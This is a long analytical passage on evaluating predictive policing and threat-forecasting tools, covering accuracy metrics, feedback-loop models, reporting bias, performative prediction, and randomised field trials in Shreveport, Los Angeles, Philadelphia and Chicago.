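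The prediction accuracy index (PAI) divides the share of crime caught by the share of area marked, so a tool that marks a single high-crime corner can score very well while missing nearly all crime. The prediction efficiency index (PEI) divides the number of crimes caught by the most that could have been caught by marking the same amount of area with perfect hindsight, so a perfect score is 1.

Neither measure compares a forecast with the map that the police already have.

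### The 2017 forecasting challenge

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, used both measures in a public contest. Contestants received five years of calls to the police in Portland, Oregon, nearly a million records. They had to submit their maps by February 28, 2017, for periods that began the next day and lasted from one week to three months. The institute scored the maps against the calls that came in during those periods, so contestants could not tune their models to the test data.

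Amstat News lists the four categories as burglary, car theft, street crimes and all calls for service. Each map could mark 0.25 to 0.75 square miles, at most 0.5% of the police department's territory.

Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*, describe their entry, which won nine prizes among the large organisations. Their model combined heat maps of past calls, which smooth individual incidents into areas of high and low density, with a more flexible statistical surface. They later scored a plain heat map with conventional settings on the same three months. Their model beat it 90% of the time, by an average of 0.16 on the PEI.

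The gain was largest for rare crimes over short periods, where the plain heat map sometimes caught nothing. For all calls together, the best entries reached nearly 0.9 in the first week and 0.97 over longer periods, and Flaxman and colleagues thought a range of methods could do this well. Burglary was much harder to predict. Their typical one-week map caught about 10% of burglaries in 0.5% of the city, a PAI of 20. That was better than earlier published methods, but Portland had only about 18 burglary calls a week, so police would have had to watch 58 squares, each 600 feet across, for a week to cover two burglaries. For burglaries over two and three months, the plain heat map won.

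Scores in the rare categories were also unstable. When Flaxman and colleagues tested settings on earlier years, 44% of the combinations for one-week burglary forecasts scored zero. Choosing settings after seeing the outcome could make a poor method look excellent. Grid choices can also inflate scores to some extent. Porter, with a colleague from PredPol, won nine of the 20 PAI categories with a method that chose the size and angle of the squares to raise the PAI. But Flaxman and colleagues found that rotating the grid added only about 0.03 to their average PEI.

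The contest left out calls about domestic violence, rape, stalking and kidnapping, among others, so it provided little evidence about the violence that police most want to prevent. Few designs test forecasts better, though, and a security agency could copy this one by collecting sealed forecasts from competing tools before the forecast period begins.

### A model scored after the answers were public

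In 2022 a University of Chicago team that included Victor Rotaru and Ishanu Chattopadhyay published a model that seemed to do far better. The team divided Chicago into squares about 1,000 feet across. For every pair of squares, software estimated whether crimes in one helped to predict crimes in the other up to 60 days later. It then combined the useful links to forecast crimes a week ahead.

The model had an area under the curve of about 0.9, which news reports wrongly described as 90% accuracy. This means that the model would rank a square with a crime above a square without one in about nine pairs out of ten. The figure doesn't measure how many flags are right. At a threshold that caught 80% of crimes, the model also flagged about a third of the cases without a crime. The team's best precision for Chicago, meaning the share of flags that were right, was 43% for property crime and 46% for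 violent crime.

Two choices made those figures easier to reach. A forecast counted as correct if the crime came a day early or a day late, and the team dropped squares that had crimes on fewer than 5% of days, which raised the base rate. The team also reported 93% accuracy for property crime in Chicago. If, as its data tables suggest, about 7% of the squares had such a crime on a given day, forecasting no crime anywhere would also be right about 93% of the time. The one-day leeway makes this comparison rough, but it is reason enough to ignore the accuracy figure.

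The team then ran its model on Portland's data and reported beating the best challenge entry in 119 of 120 comparisons. The contestants had one attempt, made before the events, while the Chicago team had access to outcomes that had been public for years. Researchers in that position can adjust a model until it does well without meaning to cheat. The result is encouraging, but only a new contest with sealed forecasts could confirm it. The team's simple baselines, time-series models that used each square's own history, were also weak, and a heat map would have been a harder test.

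Chattopadhyay conceded that the model is "not magical", and his team doubted that any statistical cleaning could remove the effect of uneven policing from crime records.

### The Most Serious Violence error

West Midlands Police, in England, led the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that built a forecast called Most Serious Violence. It scored people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. According to the force's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the tool was nearly ready for use, and the developers had checked its results against later data that the model had not seen.

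The developers believed that of every 100 people the model rated as high risk, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire would go on to commit such an offence. They then found a flaw in the code, and in July 2020 they told West Midlands Police's ethics committee that the true precision was "significantly lower" (West Midlands Police, *National Data Analytics Solution*, 2020). A reviewer from outside the project had already examined the model and recommended changes to the mix of training examples, the choice of algorithm and the number of variables, but none of the recommendations was about whether the data were right.

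The force called this a coding flaw and did not say exactly what went wrong. Data leakage is a common error with the same symptom. It occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into a model's training data or inputs. Suppose a model must forecast, as of January 2017, who will commit a knife offence by January 2019, and one input is the number of police intelligence reports about each person. If a programmer counts all the reports on file instead of only those filed before January 2017, the total includes reports that officers wrote because of a later stabbing. The model then learns that people with many reports go on to stab someone, and it appears much more accurate in testing than it would be in real use.

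Testing on people the model has never seen will not reveal this error, because their records contain the same faulty count. The error becomes obvious only in live use, when the later reports do not exist yet. A cruder mistake is to test a model on its own training data. The AI Incident Database describes a University of Cambridge review of more than 400 medical AI models. The reviewers judged all of them fatally flawed, some for this reason.

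To guard against leakage when choosing settings for a one-week forecast, Flaxman and colleagues trained on data up to the end of February and tested on the first week of March, in each of four years. A silent run is safer still, because its forecasts are made before the events happen. Leakage is also a concern when testing a threat-forecasting tool on past attackers, because investigators open files, collect messages and add labels after an attack, and it takes careful work to reconstruct what an analyst could have seen the day before.

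After fixing the code, the developers tried five definitions of the harm. Precision was highest when they no longer required the offence to be a first one or to involve a weapon, which made the event they were forecasting more common. About 1.9% of the roughly 400,000 people in the data would commit such an offence, so picking people at random would have been right about 1.9% of the time.

The developers also compared the model with West Midlands Police's existing method for choosing people for its knife-crime programme, a comparison missing from the earlier claims. Applied to old data, the existing method picked 65 people, of whom 24 (37%) went on to commit serious violence within two years. This method was already about 19 times better than chance. The model rated 29 of the 65 as being at elevated risk, and 13 of them (45%) went on to commit serious violence. So did 11 of the other 36 (31%).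 With numbers this small, the gap could easily be luck, and the force itself called the results preliminary.

The ethics committee had already raised doubts that spring, after hearing about the coding errors but before seeing the reworked model. In West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020), one member warned that an inaccurate model could lead to coercive action against people the police had no reasonable basis to suspect. The committee asked the developers to consider whether police data could support forecasts of violence. The force later paused the model because it relied on prediction, and by the time of West Midlands Police's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2021) it was building a separate dashboard of violent crime without forecasts. The developers deserve credit for finding the errors themselves before any officer had used the scores.

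### What old logs leave out

Auditors who work from crime reports miss crimes that nobody reported. A 2019 report by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. If unreported robberies in Plainfield followed the same pattern as reported ones, the true success rates for Geolitica and for a random square would both be more than twice as high, and the ratio between them would stay the same. But if victims in some neighbourhoods report less than others, both the software and the audit will undercount crime there, and comparing them will not expose the mistake. Auditors of threat forecasts have a similar problem with plots that nobody discovered.

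Plainfield's reports also did not show whether a member of the public or a patrolling officer had reported each offence. Drug possession is mostly a discovered incident, recorded because officers were looking where it happened. When The Markup compared the predictions with every type of crime report, including drug possession, the share that matched rose to 18%, which could partly reflect where officers spent their time.

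Plainfield avoided the problem of suppressed outcomes, where patrols prevent the crimes that were predicted, only because its police ignored the software. In a city that used it, excluding the squares officers visited would leave out those they thought most dangerous and make the software look worse than it was.

An auditor also cannot tell from old logs whether patrols would have helped. The software made 286 predictions in Plainfield for each robbery or assault it anticipated. Visiting each predicted square for 20 minutes, the average length of the recorded patrols, would have taken officers about 95 hours. A 20-minute visit also covers only 3% of an 11-hour shift, so an officer who went to the right square would usually have been elsewhere when the crime happened. The value of those patrols would have depended on how long the effect of a visit lasts after the officer leaves.

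## Models and simulations of how forecasts reshape their own data

A police force changes its own records when it follows its forecasts, which Plainfield's did not. Officers who patrol a square marked by the forecast may record offences that nobody would otherwise have noticed, which makes the forecast look right. They may also scare off a burglar, which makes it look wrong. An auditor who compares the forecasts with these records is therefore partly measuring the effects of the patrols.

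### A feedback loop in two districts

The feedback loop usually starts with unequal records. Suppose drug possession is equally common in two districts, but police have spent more time in one and recorded more of it there. Software trained on those records flags that district, and officers go there. They find drugs, as they would have in either district, and file reports. Nobody files reports from the other district because no officer is looking there. The next forecast for the flagged district is then even higher.

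*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this feedback to a model simple enough to solve. An urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. An officer who discovers an incident there adds another ball of the same colour. Patrols therefore follow recorded incidents, which may differ from the crimes that occur.

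Let a visit to A find an incident with probability 0.6 and a visit to B with probability 0.4. Patrols that matched the crime rates would spend 60% of their time in A. If A has a records and B has b, one visit adds on average 0.6 × a ÷ (a + b) records to A and 0.4 × b ÷ (a + b) to B. In percentage terms, A's records always grow one and a half times as fast as B's. Starting from 10 records each, the average path is:

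b/10 = (a/10)^(2/3)

| Records in A | Records in B | Visits so far | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 80 | 40 | about 190 | 67% |
| 640 | 160 | about 1,400 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 19,000 | 91% |

The share reaches the correct 60% after about 70 visits and keeps climbing. Ensign and colleagues proved that it eventually approaches 100% with any difference in crime between the two districts, even if a visit finds an incident 11% of the time in one and 10% in the other.

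The eventual outcome can take a very long time to arrive. One officer making one visit a day would need about 52 years to make 19,000 visits, though a force making 50 a day would need only about a year. With rates of 11% and 10%, the busier district does not reach a 91% share on the average path until it has about a trillion records. When crime rates are similar, the result for equal rates is more useful. With equal rates, patrols on average stay split as the original records were. If A starts with 20 records and B with 10, A can expect two thirds of the patrols forever, although it has no more crime than B.

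Real software can do worse than the urn because it usually marks the highest-ranked places instead of spreading patrols in proportion to past records. Suppose the officer always visits the district with more records and tosses a coin when they are tied. The first recorded incident then determines where every later patrol goes, and it has a 40% chance of happening in B, the safer district.

An audit of the records would miss the problem. With 10,000 records from A and 1,000 from the other area, the model forecasts that 91% of incidents will be in A. Since officers look mostly in A, 94% of the next incidents they record will be there, and the forecast will seem slightly too low.

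### Discarding records to correct the loop

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the incidents police discover. Police keep each one with a probability equal to the share of patrols they sent elsewhere. Suppose A has 10,000 records and B has 1,000, and officers divide 1,100 visits in the same proportion. They find 600 incidents in 1,000 visits to A and 40 in 100 visits to B. They keep one in eleven of the incidents from A, about 55, and ten in eleven of those from B, about 36. A's share of the new records is then 60%, which matches the rates of 0.6 incidents per visit in A and 0.4 in B.

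This works from any starting point. The expected number of records kept per visit is 0.6 × a/(a + b) × b/(a + b) for A and 0.4 × b/(a + b) × a/(a + b) for B. Both expressions contain the same two fractions, so new records arrive in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 on average.

The correction leaves the old records in place. If A starts with 10,000 records and the other area with 1,000, the police would have to add 57,000 corrected records before A's share fell to 65%. A force that adopts the correction late should therefore also delete or discount its old data. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round, much as PredPol drops older crimes.

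### Drug crime in Oakland

We can learn little from the model about how unequal real police records are. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined this for drug crime in Oakland, California. It combined a synthetic population matching the city's residents with a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area used illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police recorded drug crime mainly in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

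Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. They described such software as "predicting future policing, not future crime". The algorithm produced this disparity without a feedback loop, by reproducing an existing imbalance. To study the loop, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed those crimes back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted areas kept widening.

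The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows only what would happen if patrols found that much extra crime. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. She added that the loop appears in the simulation wherever the drug users live.

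Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. The area with the most records had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, although estimated drug use in the first was only about one and a half times as high. Patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would have gone to the first area 61% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the uncorrected urn model allocated every patrol there, while the corrected model settled near the right share. In 300 simulations of a year, PredPol's algorithm gave forecasts that varied widely and missed the right share. Correcting its inputs made the forecasts vary around the right share, though they remained noisy. The correction therefore works without access to a vendor's code, provided the police know how often they patrolled each area.

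### Victim reports

PredPol responded to such studies by saying that its software used neither drug offences nor arrests. The makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said their data came from victims. Someone whose home has been burgled usually calls the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so patrols should have little effect on the records.

The evidence mostly suggests that feedback loops are weaker for crimes with victims. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports a field trial in Pittsburgh, notes that these loops can arise with victimless crimes such as drug offences, but that reports of the crimes forecast in the trial depend less on police presence. Officers made only four arrests during the trial's 20,000 patrols. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024),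 victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers at the scene report about 6%.

The urn model can include victim reports, which arrive from both districts at the true rates wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, A gets about 65% of patrols instead of 100%. If discoveries make up only 6% of the records, A gets about 61%, almost exactly the right share. The runaway loop is therefore a serious risk for offences that officers must go looking for, but a minor one for burglary.

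Victim reports are still inaccurate, because victims in some areas report a smaller share of crimes than victims in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated the consequences for Bogotá, Colombia. A survey of about 10,000 residents had found that the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers generated six years of imaginary crimes that matched each district's crime rate, then deleted the share that victims there would not have reported. They trained a model like PredPol's on about four years of this data. On each of the next 189 days, the model marked the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares where it predicted the most crime.

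When the model learned from every crime, it marked about the right number of squares in each district. When it learned only from reported crimes, it marked about 20% of the correct number in Usaquén, which had the city's highest rate of victims and lowest rate of reporting. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, it marked 126% of the correct number. A square in a third district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors came from the data.

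Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate helped only partly. Most districts then had roughly the right number of marked squares, but often the wrong ones. Crimes went unreported at random, and a single multiplier for a whole district could not restore them. Akpinar and colleagues concluded that a full correction would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, which compares an area's records with those of similar areas to find reporting that looks unusual, but cannot show how much crime is missing.

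Auditors also cannot assume that poor or minority areas report least. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that residents report more when they consider the police just and legitimate. If heavy patrolling damages or builds that trust, victim reports depend on patrols.

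### Baltimore

Police without forecasting software also patrol where they have recorded crime, so the feedback loop may be no worse with the software than without it. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* by simulating patrols in Baltimore assigned by PredPol's algorithm and by two heat maps of the kind police have long used to find hot spots, one based on a month of crime data and the other on a year.

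Each simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019, and treated the city's real crime records as the full set of crimes. Every officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there. The next day's patrols depended on past crimes plus those that officers had detected. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the data used (detected crimes alone, or with a random 40% of crimes added as victim reports).

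All three methods showed feedback. On average, PredPol's officers detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. PredPol was also usually the fairest. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police relative to crime was smallest under PredPol in six settings, and inequality among individual neighbourhoods was also smallest under PredPol in six. But that inequality grew over the 300 days in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with only three under the heat map based on a year of crime. By most measures, PredPol's bias also grew faster. On the last day, the one-year heat map detected the most crime in six settings, which hints that PredPol's advantage might not last. However, one day's result is weak evidence, and crime patterns were also changing during the year.

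The direction of the bias depended on the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, they shifted towards white ones in most settings. A short comparison would probably miss such gradual shifts, which is one reason to be cautious about a Los Angeles trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between patrols chosen by software and those chosen by analysts.

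Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not let patrols deter crime and uses one reporting rate for every neighbourhood, an assumption the Bogotá study showed to be dangerous. The 50% chance of detection was also a guess. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs such simulations under many assumptions and ranks the assumptions by how much they affect long-term fairness. A police force could use it to learn which guesses to replace with measurements before buying a forecasting tool.

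### Forecasts that prevent their own confirmation

Simulations that omit deterrence leave out the purpose of patrols. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and includes crime forecasts among its examples. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. Three economists replied in 1954 that at least one forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

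Suppose a street has a 40% chance of a burglary this week if nobody patrols it. Police send patrols in proportion to the forecast, and the patrols cut the risk by 6 percentage points for every 10 points in the forecast. A forecast of 40%, which is correct for the unpatrolled street, brings enough patrols to cut the risk to 16%, so the forecast looks far too high. A forecast of 25% brings fewer patrols, which cut the risk only to 25%, so the forecast looks accurate even though a burglary is more likely than under the 40% forecast.

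Developers who retrained the software on each week's results would move the forecast from 40% to 16%, then 30%, then 22%, and eventually 25%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this when outcomes respond weakly enough to the model, and showed that it may never settle otherwise. Once it settles, retraining on new data no longer changes the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since data that a model has shaped cannot show that a different model would do better.

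Hospitals have the same problem with suppressed outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. When doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the pressure holds, the model seems to have overstated the risk. The models that prompt the most effective treatment can therefore have the worst measured accuracy.

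Retraining a risk model on data collected while it was in use may undo its benefit. Scotland calculates a monthly score for almost every resident's risk of emergency admission to hospital, and family doctors can see it. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built a new version from records made while the old score was in use. If doctors had used the old score to keep some patients out of hospital, a new model could rate similar patients as low-risk, and doctors might stop helping them. Liley and colleagues discuss this problem.

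A forecast can also cause the harm it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so the hospital refuses them the treatment and they die. Retraining then lowers the estimate to zero. The model looks accurate throughout. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes the general point that a model can be causing harm even if its accuracy is unchanged after it comes into use, and that a drop in accuracy can be a sign of benefit.

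### Why threat forecasts are more exposed

The best defence of police software is that most of its data come from victims. A company screening chatbot conversations has almost no equivalent to victim reports, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack will not report it, and the intended victim doesn't know about the request. Nearly every case on file is a discovered incident rather than a reported one, so the urn model applies almost in its worst form.

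Suppose users writing in two languages misuse a chatbot equally often, but reviewers spend 90% of their time on one language because an early classifier flagged it more. They will find nine times as many cases in it. If the company trains the next classifier on confirmed cases without correcting for this, the classifier can learn to treat the language as a warning sign. Retraining on flagged cases also gives the new classifier no examples of the kinds of misuse that the old one always missed. Similarly, an intelligence agency that watches one community closely will find more false documents and illegal weapons there than in communities it ignores, and its software may rate that community as more dangerous.

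Forecasts of violence also become impossible to confirm once the company bans the user or the police visit them. If a team short of outcomes counted each ban or referral as a correct forecast, it would only be measuring how often its reviewers agree with its software.

### Random review and weighting

Random samples of unflagged cases, already the usual way to find what a tool misses, also weaken the loop. Evaluators who use them must weight each case by one divided by its chance of being looked at. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952, and Ensign and colleagues point out that their own discarding rule is a version of it. In the two-district example, each incident found in A would count as 1.1 and each one in B as 11. The 600 and 40 incidents become 660 and 440, which again gives A a 60% share, and the police need not discard any data.

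Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read all the flagged ones and find 300 cases of misuse. They also read a random 1% of the other 99,000 and find three. From the raw counts, the tool appears to have caught 300 of 303 cases, or 99%. But each of the three cases in the sample represents about 100 among the unflagged conversations, so the best estimate is that the tool missed 300 cases and caught half of all cases. Because that estimate depends on only three cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 83%.

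A random sample is almost useless for planned attacks, as the 3/n bound showed. Reviewers can instead sample more heavily just below the threshold. If they read perhaps one in ten conversations there and one in a thousand elsewhere, they weight each sampled conversation by 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. They can also measure the feedback loop on more common kinds of misuse that the same classifier handles. Either way, the company has to record each case's chance of review at the time, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of review.

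Random review cannot recover outcomes that a response prevented, because it does not show what a flagged person would have done if left alone. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials, in which some hospital units use a model and others do not, or weighting patients by their chance of receiving the treatment they got. Weighting requires similar patients who were treated differently. A threat team might have comparable cases if, for example, a backlog delayed its response to some flags for reasons unrelated to the danger. It would be unethical to leave a credible murder threat alone to get better data, but the team can at least record what its response uncovered, such as a weapon, a written plan or evidence that the person was writing fiction.

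## Field trials of whether forecasts prevent crime

Random assignment avoids the problem of suppressed outcomes. If evaluators randomly choose which districts or days get a forecast, the rest show roughly what would have happened without one, so the evaluators don't need to know which burglaries the patrols prevented. Police forces have run only a handful of such trials, and most were too small to be conclusive.

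### Shreveport

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a statistical model that their analysts had built. The model estimated the chance that each 400-foot square would have at least one property crime in the next month. Its seven inputs included recent property crimes, vandalism, juvenile arrests and the presence of residents on probation or parole. Maps showed squares with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and riskier ones in red.

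*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (RAND, 2014) reports what it calls the first published randomised trial of predictive policing. For the 29-week trial, researchers matched six of Shreveport's 13 police districts on past crime and randomly chose three to receive forecast maps. All six had overtime money for operations against property crime, but the other three chose their targets from ordinary maps of recent crime. The trial therefore compared the forecast with what the police would otherwise have used, which few other evaluations have done.

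Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district with the forecasts and by about 24 without them, compared with the same months a year earlier. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54. With about 357 offences per district in the earlier period, the result is compatible with anything from a cut of a third to an increase of a quarter. RAND estimated the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, at between 8% and 30%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to reach that level.

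The forecast was weak. When the analysts checked it against crimes from late 2011, the orange and red squares contained 48% of property crimes. But only 25% of red squares had a crime in a given month, although red was supposed to mean at least a 60% chance of one. The maps barely changed from month to month, and officers told the researchers they already knew where the hot spots were.

The response was also uneven. The plan relied on monthly meetings to agree on tactics, but these never happened. The commander of two forecast districts sent out two cars with two officers each, freed the officers from routine calls, and had them question people about local burglaries. The commander of the third used two cars with one officer each, who also answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime dropped from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400 as officers fell ill, took leave or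 lost interest.

During the first four months, when effort was high, crime in the first commander's two districts fell 35% compared with their matched districts. Supporters could reasonably cite this as a hint that predictive policing works, but RAND warned against reading more into it, because the researchers singled out those months only after the trial ended and ran 18 tests, and because crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much in earlier years.

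### Los Angeles and Kent

The most favourable trial result comes from PredPol's developers, in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). In three Los Angeles police divisions, a crime analyst and the PredPol algorithm each marked 20 squares, 150 metres across, for every shift. A random draw decided which set officers received that day. The two kinds of map looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew there was any difference. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013.

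The set of forecasts that officers did not receive served as a silent run, meaning it was scored but not used. In the Southwest division, the software's unused squares contained 4.7% of the property crimes that the trial counted, and the analyst's contained 2.1%. A second trial, in Kent, England, was silent throughout. Over 58 days, the software's squares contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. The R Street Institute credits the software with reducing crime in both places, but no Kent officer saw a forecast.

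The software clearly beat the analysts on accuracy, but the analysts were a modest baseline. None of the three analysts tested this way did significantly better than a map of the past week's crimes, which the software also beat. Because 62% of the software's squares were still in place 30 days later, a map of the past year's crimes would have been a harder test, but the trial did not include one.

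The best-known result is that patrols guided by the software cut crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by relating each day's crime to the minutes officers spent in the marked squares. On software days, each 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division, compared with an estimated 58 if there had been no such patrols. The estimated effect of patrols guided by analysts was about half as large and was not statistically significant.

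CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant advantage over patrols chosen by analysts, but the paper doesn't show that. Although only one of the two estimates is statistically significant, they are not significantly different from each other. They differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, and their standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.67 in that difference.

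The paper's crime counts allow a more direct comparison, because chance determined which days used which map.

| Division | Crimes per day with software map | Crimes per day with analyst map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on software days, but chance could easily produce a gap of several per cent in either direction. The trial was too small to determine whether the software prevented more crime than the analysts did.

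There are two other reasons to doubt the 7.4%. First, the map was chosen at random, but the time officers spent in its squares was not. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they have more spare time on days with less crime, so more patrol time would coincide with less crime even if the patrols did nothing. Second, the figure is large for the area covered. If patrols had prevented every crime in Southwest's software squares, crime in the division would have fallen by only 4.7%. A larger cut requires deterrence to spread well beyond the squares. That is possible, and Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours.

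Mohler and another author, P. Jeffrey Brantingham, founded PredPol. Five of the seven authors held stock in the company, and the other two worked for the police forces that took part. The paper discloses all this. The company's financial interest is a reason to examine the choices the researchers made after the random draw, such as measuring the benefit against no patrols, though it has no bearing on the draw itself. The paper's projected saving of $17 million a year for Los Angeles also depends on that comparison. By the same method, patrols guided by analysts would save $8 million.

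### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

In 2018 PredPol's two founders and a colleague used the same experiment to examine whether the software led to biased arrests. They found no significant difference between software days and analyst days in the share of arrests that were of people from minority groups. Officers made more arrests in the squares chosen by software than in those chosen by analysts, but the software's squares also had more crime. After the researchers adjusted for that, arrests in the software's squares were lower or unchanged.

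This is evidence that replacing an analyst with software did not make the racial balance of arrests noticeably worse, but it leaves most of the concern about bias untested. The analysts' maps also came from police records, so similar racial shares could mean that both methods were fair or that both were equally unfair. Even with similar shares, there were more arrests in the software's squares, and the adjustment for crime assumes that recorded crime is accurate. The study counted arrests, but many of the encounters that people resent are stops and searches that lead to no arrest. The trial was too short to detect the slow drift seen in the Baltimore simulations. It also provides little evidence about software trained on drug offences, because its target crimes were burglary and car crime.

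### Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of policing the areas where software forecast crime. It randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In the first group, supervisors told officers at the start of each shift which map squares the HunchLab software had picked. The second group did the same and also assigned a marked car to patrol only those squares. The third used an unmarked car instead, usually with officers in plain clothes. The fourth policed as usual without the software. The police ran the trial for eight hours a day over three months of 2015 for property crime, then repeated it that winter for violent crime with newly drawn groups.

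Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the forecast squares than the control districts. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), with a confidence interval from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. In the eight hours after the cars left, the chance of a property crime was about 40% lower, but this difference was not significant either. The other two responses made no noticeable difference to property crime. Recorded violence was higher in all three groups than in the control districts, but the counts were tiny and none of the differences was significant.

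The crime counts were small because the areas were small. In the areas under study, the five control districts together recorded only 68 property crimes in the property phase and 24 violent crimes in the winter phase. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the 31% amounted to about three crimes prevented in three months in three patrolled squares. A car working eight hours a day for 90 days spends 720 hours on patrol, so even if the effect was real, each prevented crime took about 240 hours of patrol. Ratcliffe and colleagues advise commanders to weigh the limited gain against the cost.

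CrimeSolutions rates the experiment "No Effects", yet reports that the fall in property crime with marked cars was statistically significant. A department relying on this summary could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about marked cars. The rating suggests that they had no effect, which the trial was too small to establish.

Unlike the trials in Shreveport and Los Angeles, this one did not compare the software with another way of choosing places. If a marked car prevented burglaries in HunchLab's squares, it might have done just as well in squares that a sergeant had picked. The software was also at a disadvantage because it had to choose three squares in every district, including quiet ones, and because its makers had added some randomness after officers in another city found it boring to return to the same places every day.

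### Chicago's list of people

Nobody has run a comparable randomised trial of a police list of likely offenders. The best evidence concerns Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police tried out in 2013. Earlier research had found that people arrested alongside someone who was later murdered were more likely to be murdered. The police used a model based on such links to pick the 426 people with the highest estimated risk of involvement in gun violence.

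According to figures John Hollywood gave the National Academies workshop, the people on the list were about 500 times as likely as the average resident to become homicide victims. Over the next year, 405 people were murdered in Chicago, three of whom were on the list. If the 426 people on the list had faced 500 times the average risk in a city of about 2.7 million, about 32 of them would have been murdered. Their actual murder rate was still about 47 times the average, but more than 99% of the victims were not on the list.

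Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. Because people were not put on the list at random, the researchers used propensity score matching, which compares listed people with unlisted people whose records gave them a similar estimated chance of being listed. They found that people on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers also found no effect on the city's homicides, but the list was too short for that test to be very informative. Even if the police had saved all three listed victims, the number of murders would have fallen by less than 1%.

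Saunders and colleagues suggest that the extra arrests may have occurred because officers used the list as a source of suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, the police were treating a forecast as evidence about past crimes. People on the list may also have differed from their matches in ways that were not in the records, which matching could not balance, in which case some of the arrests would have happened even without the list.

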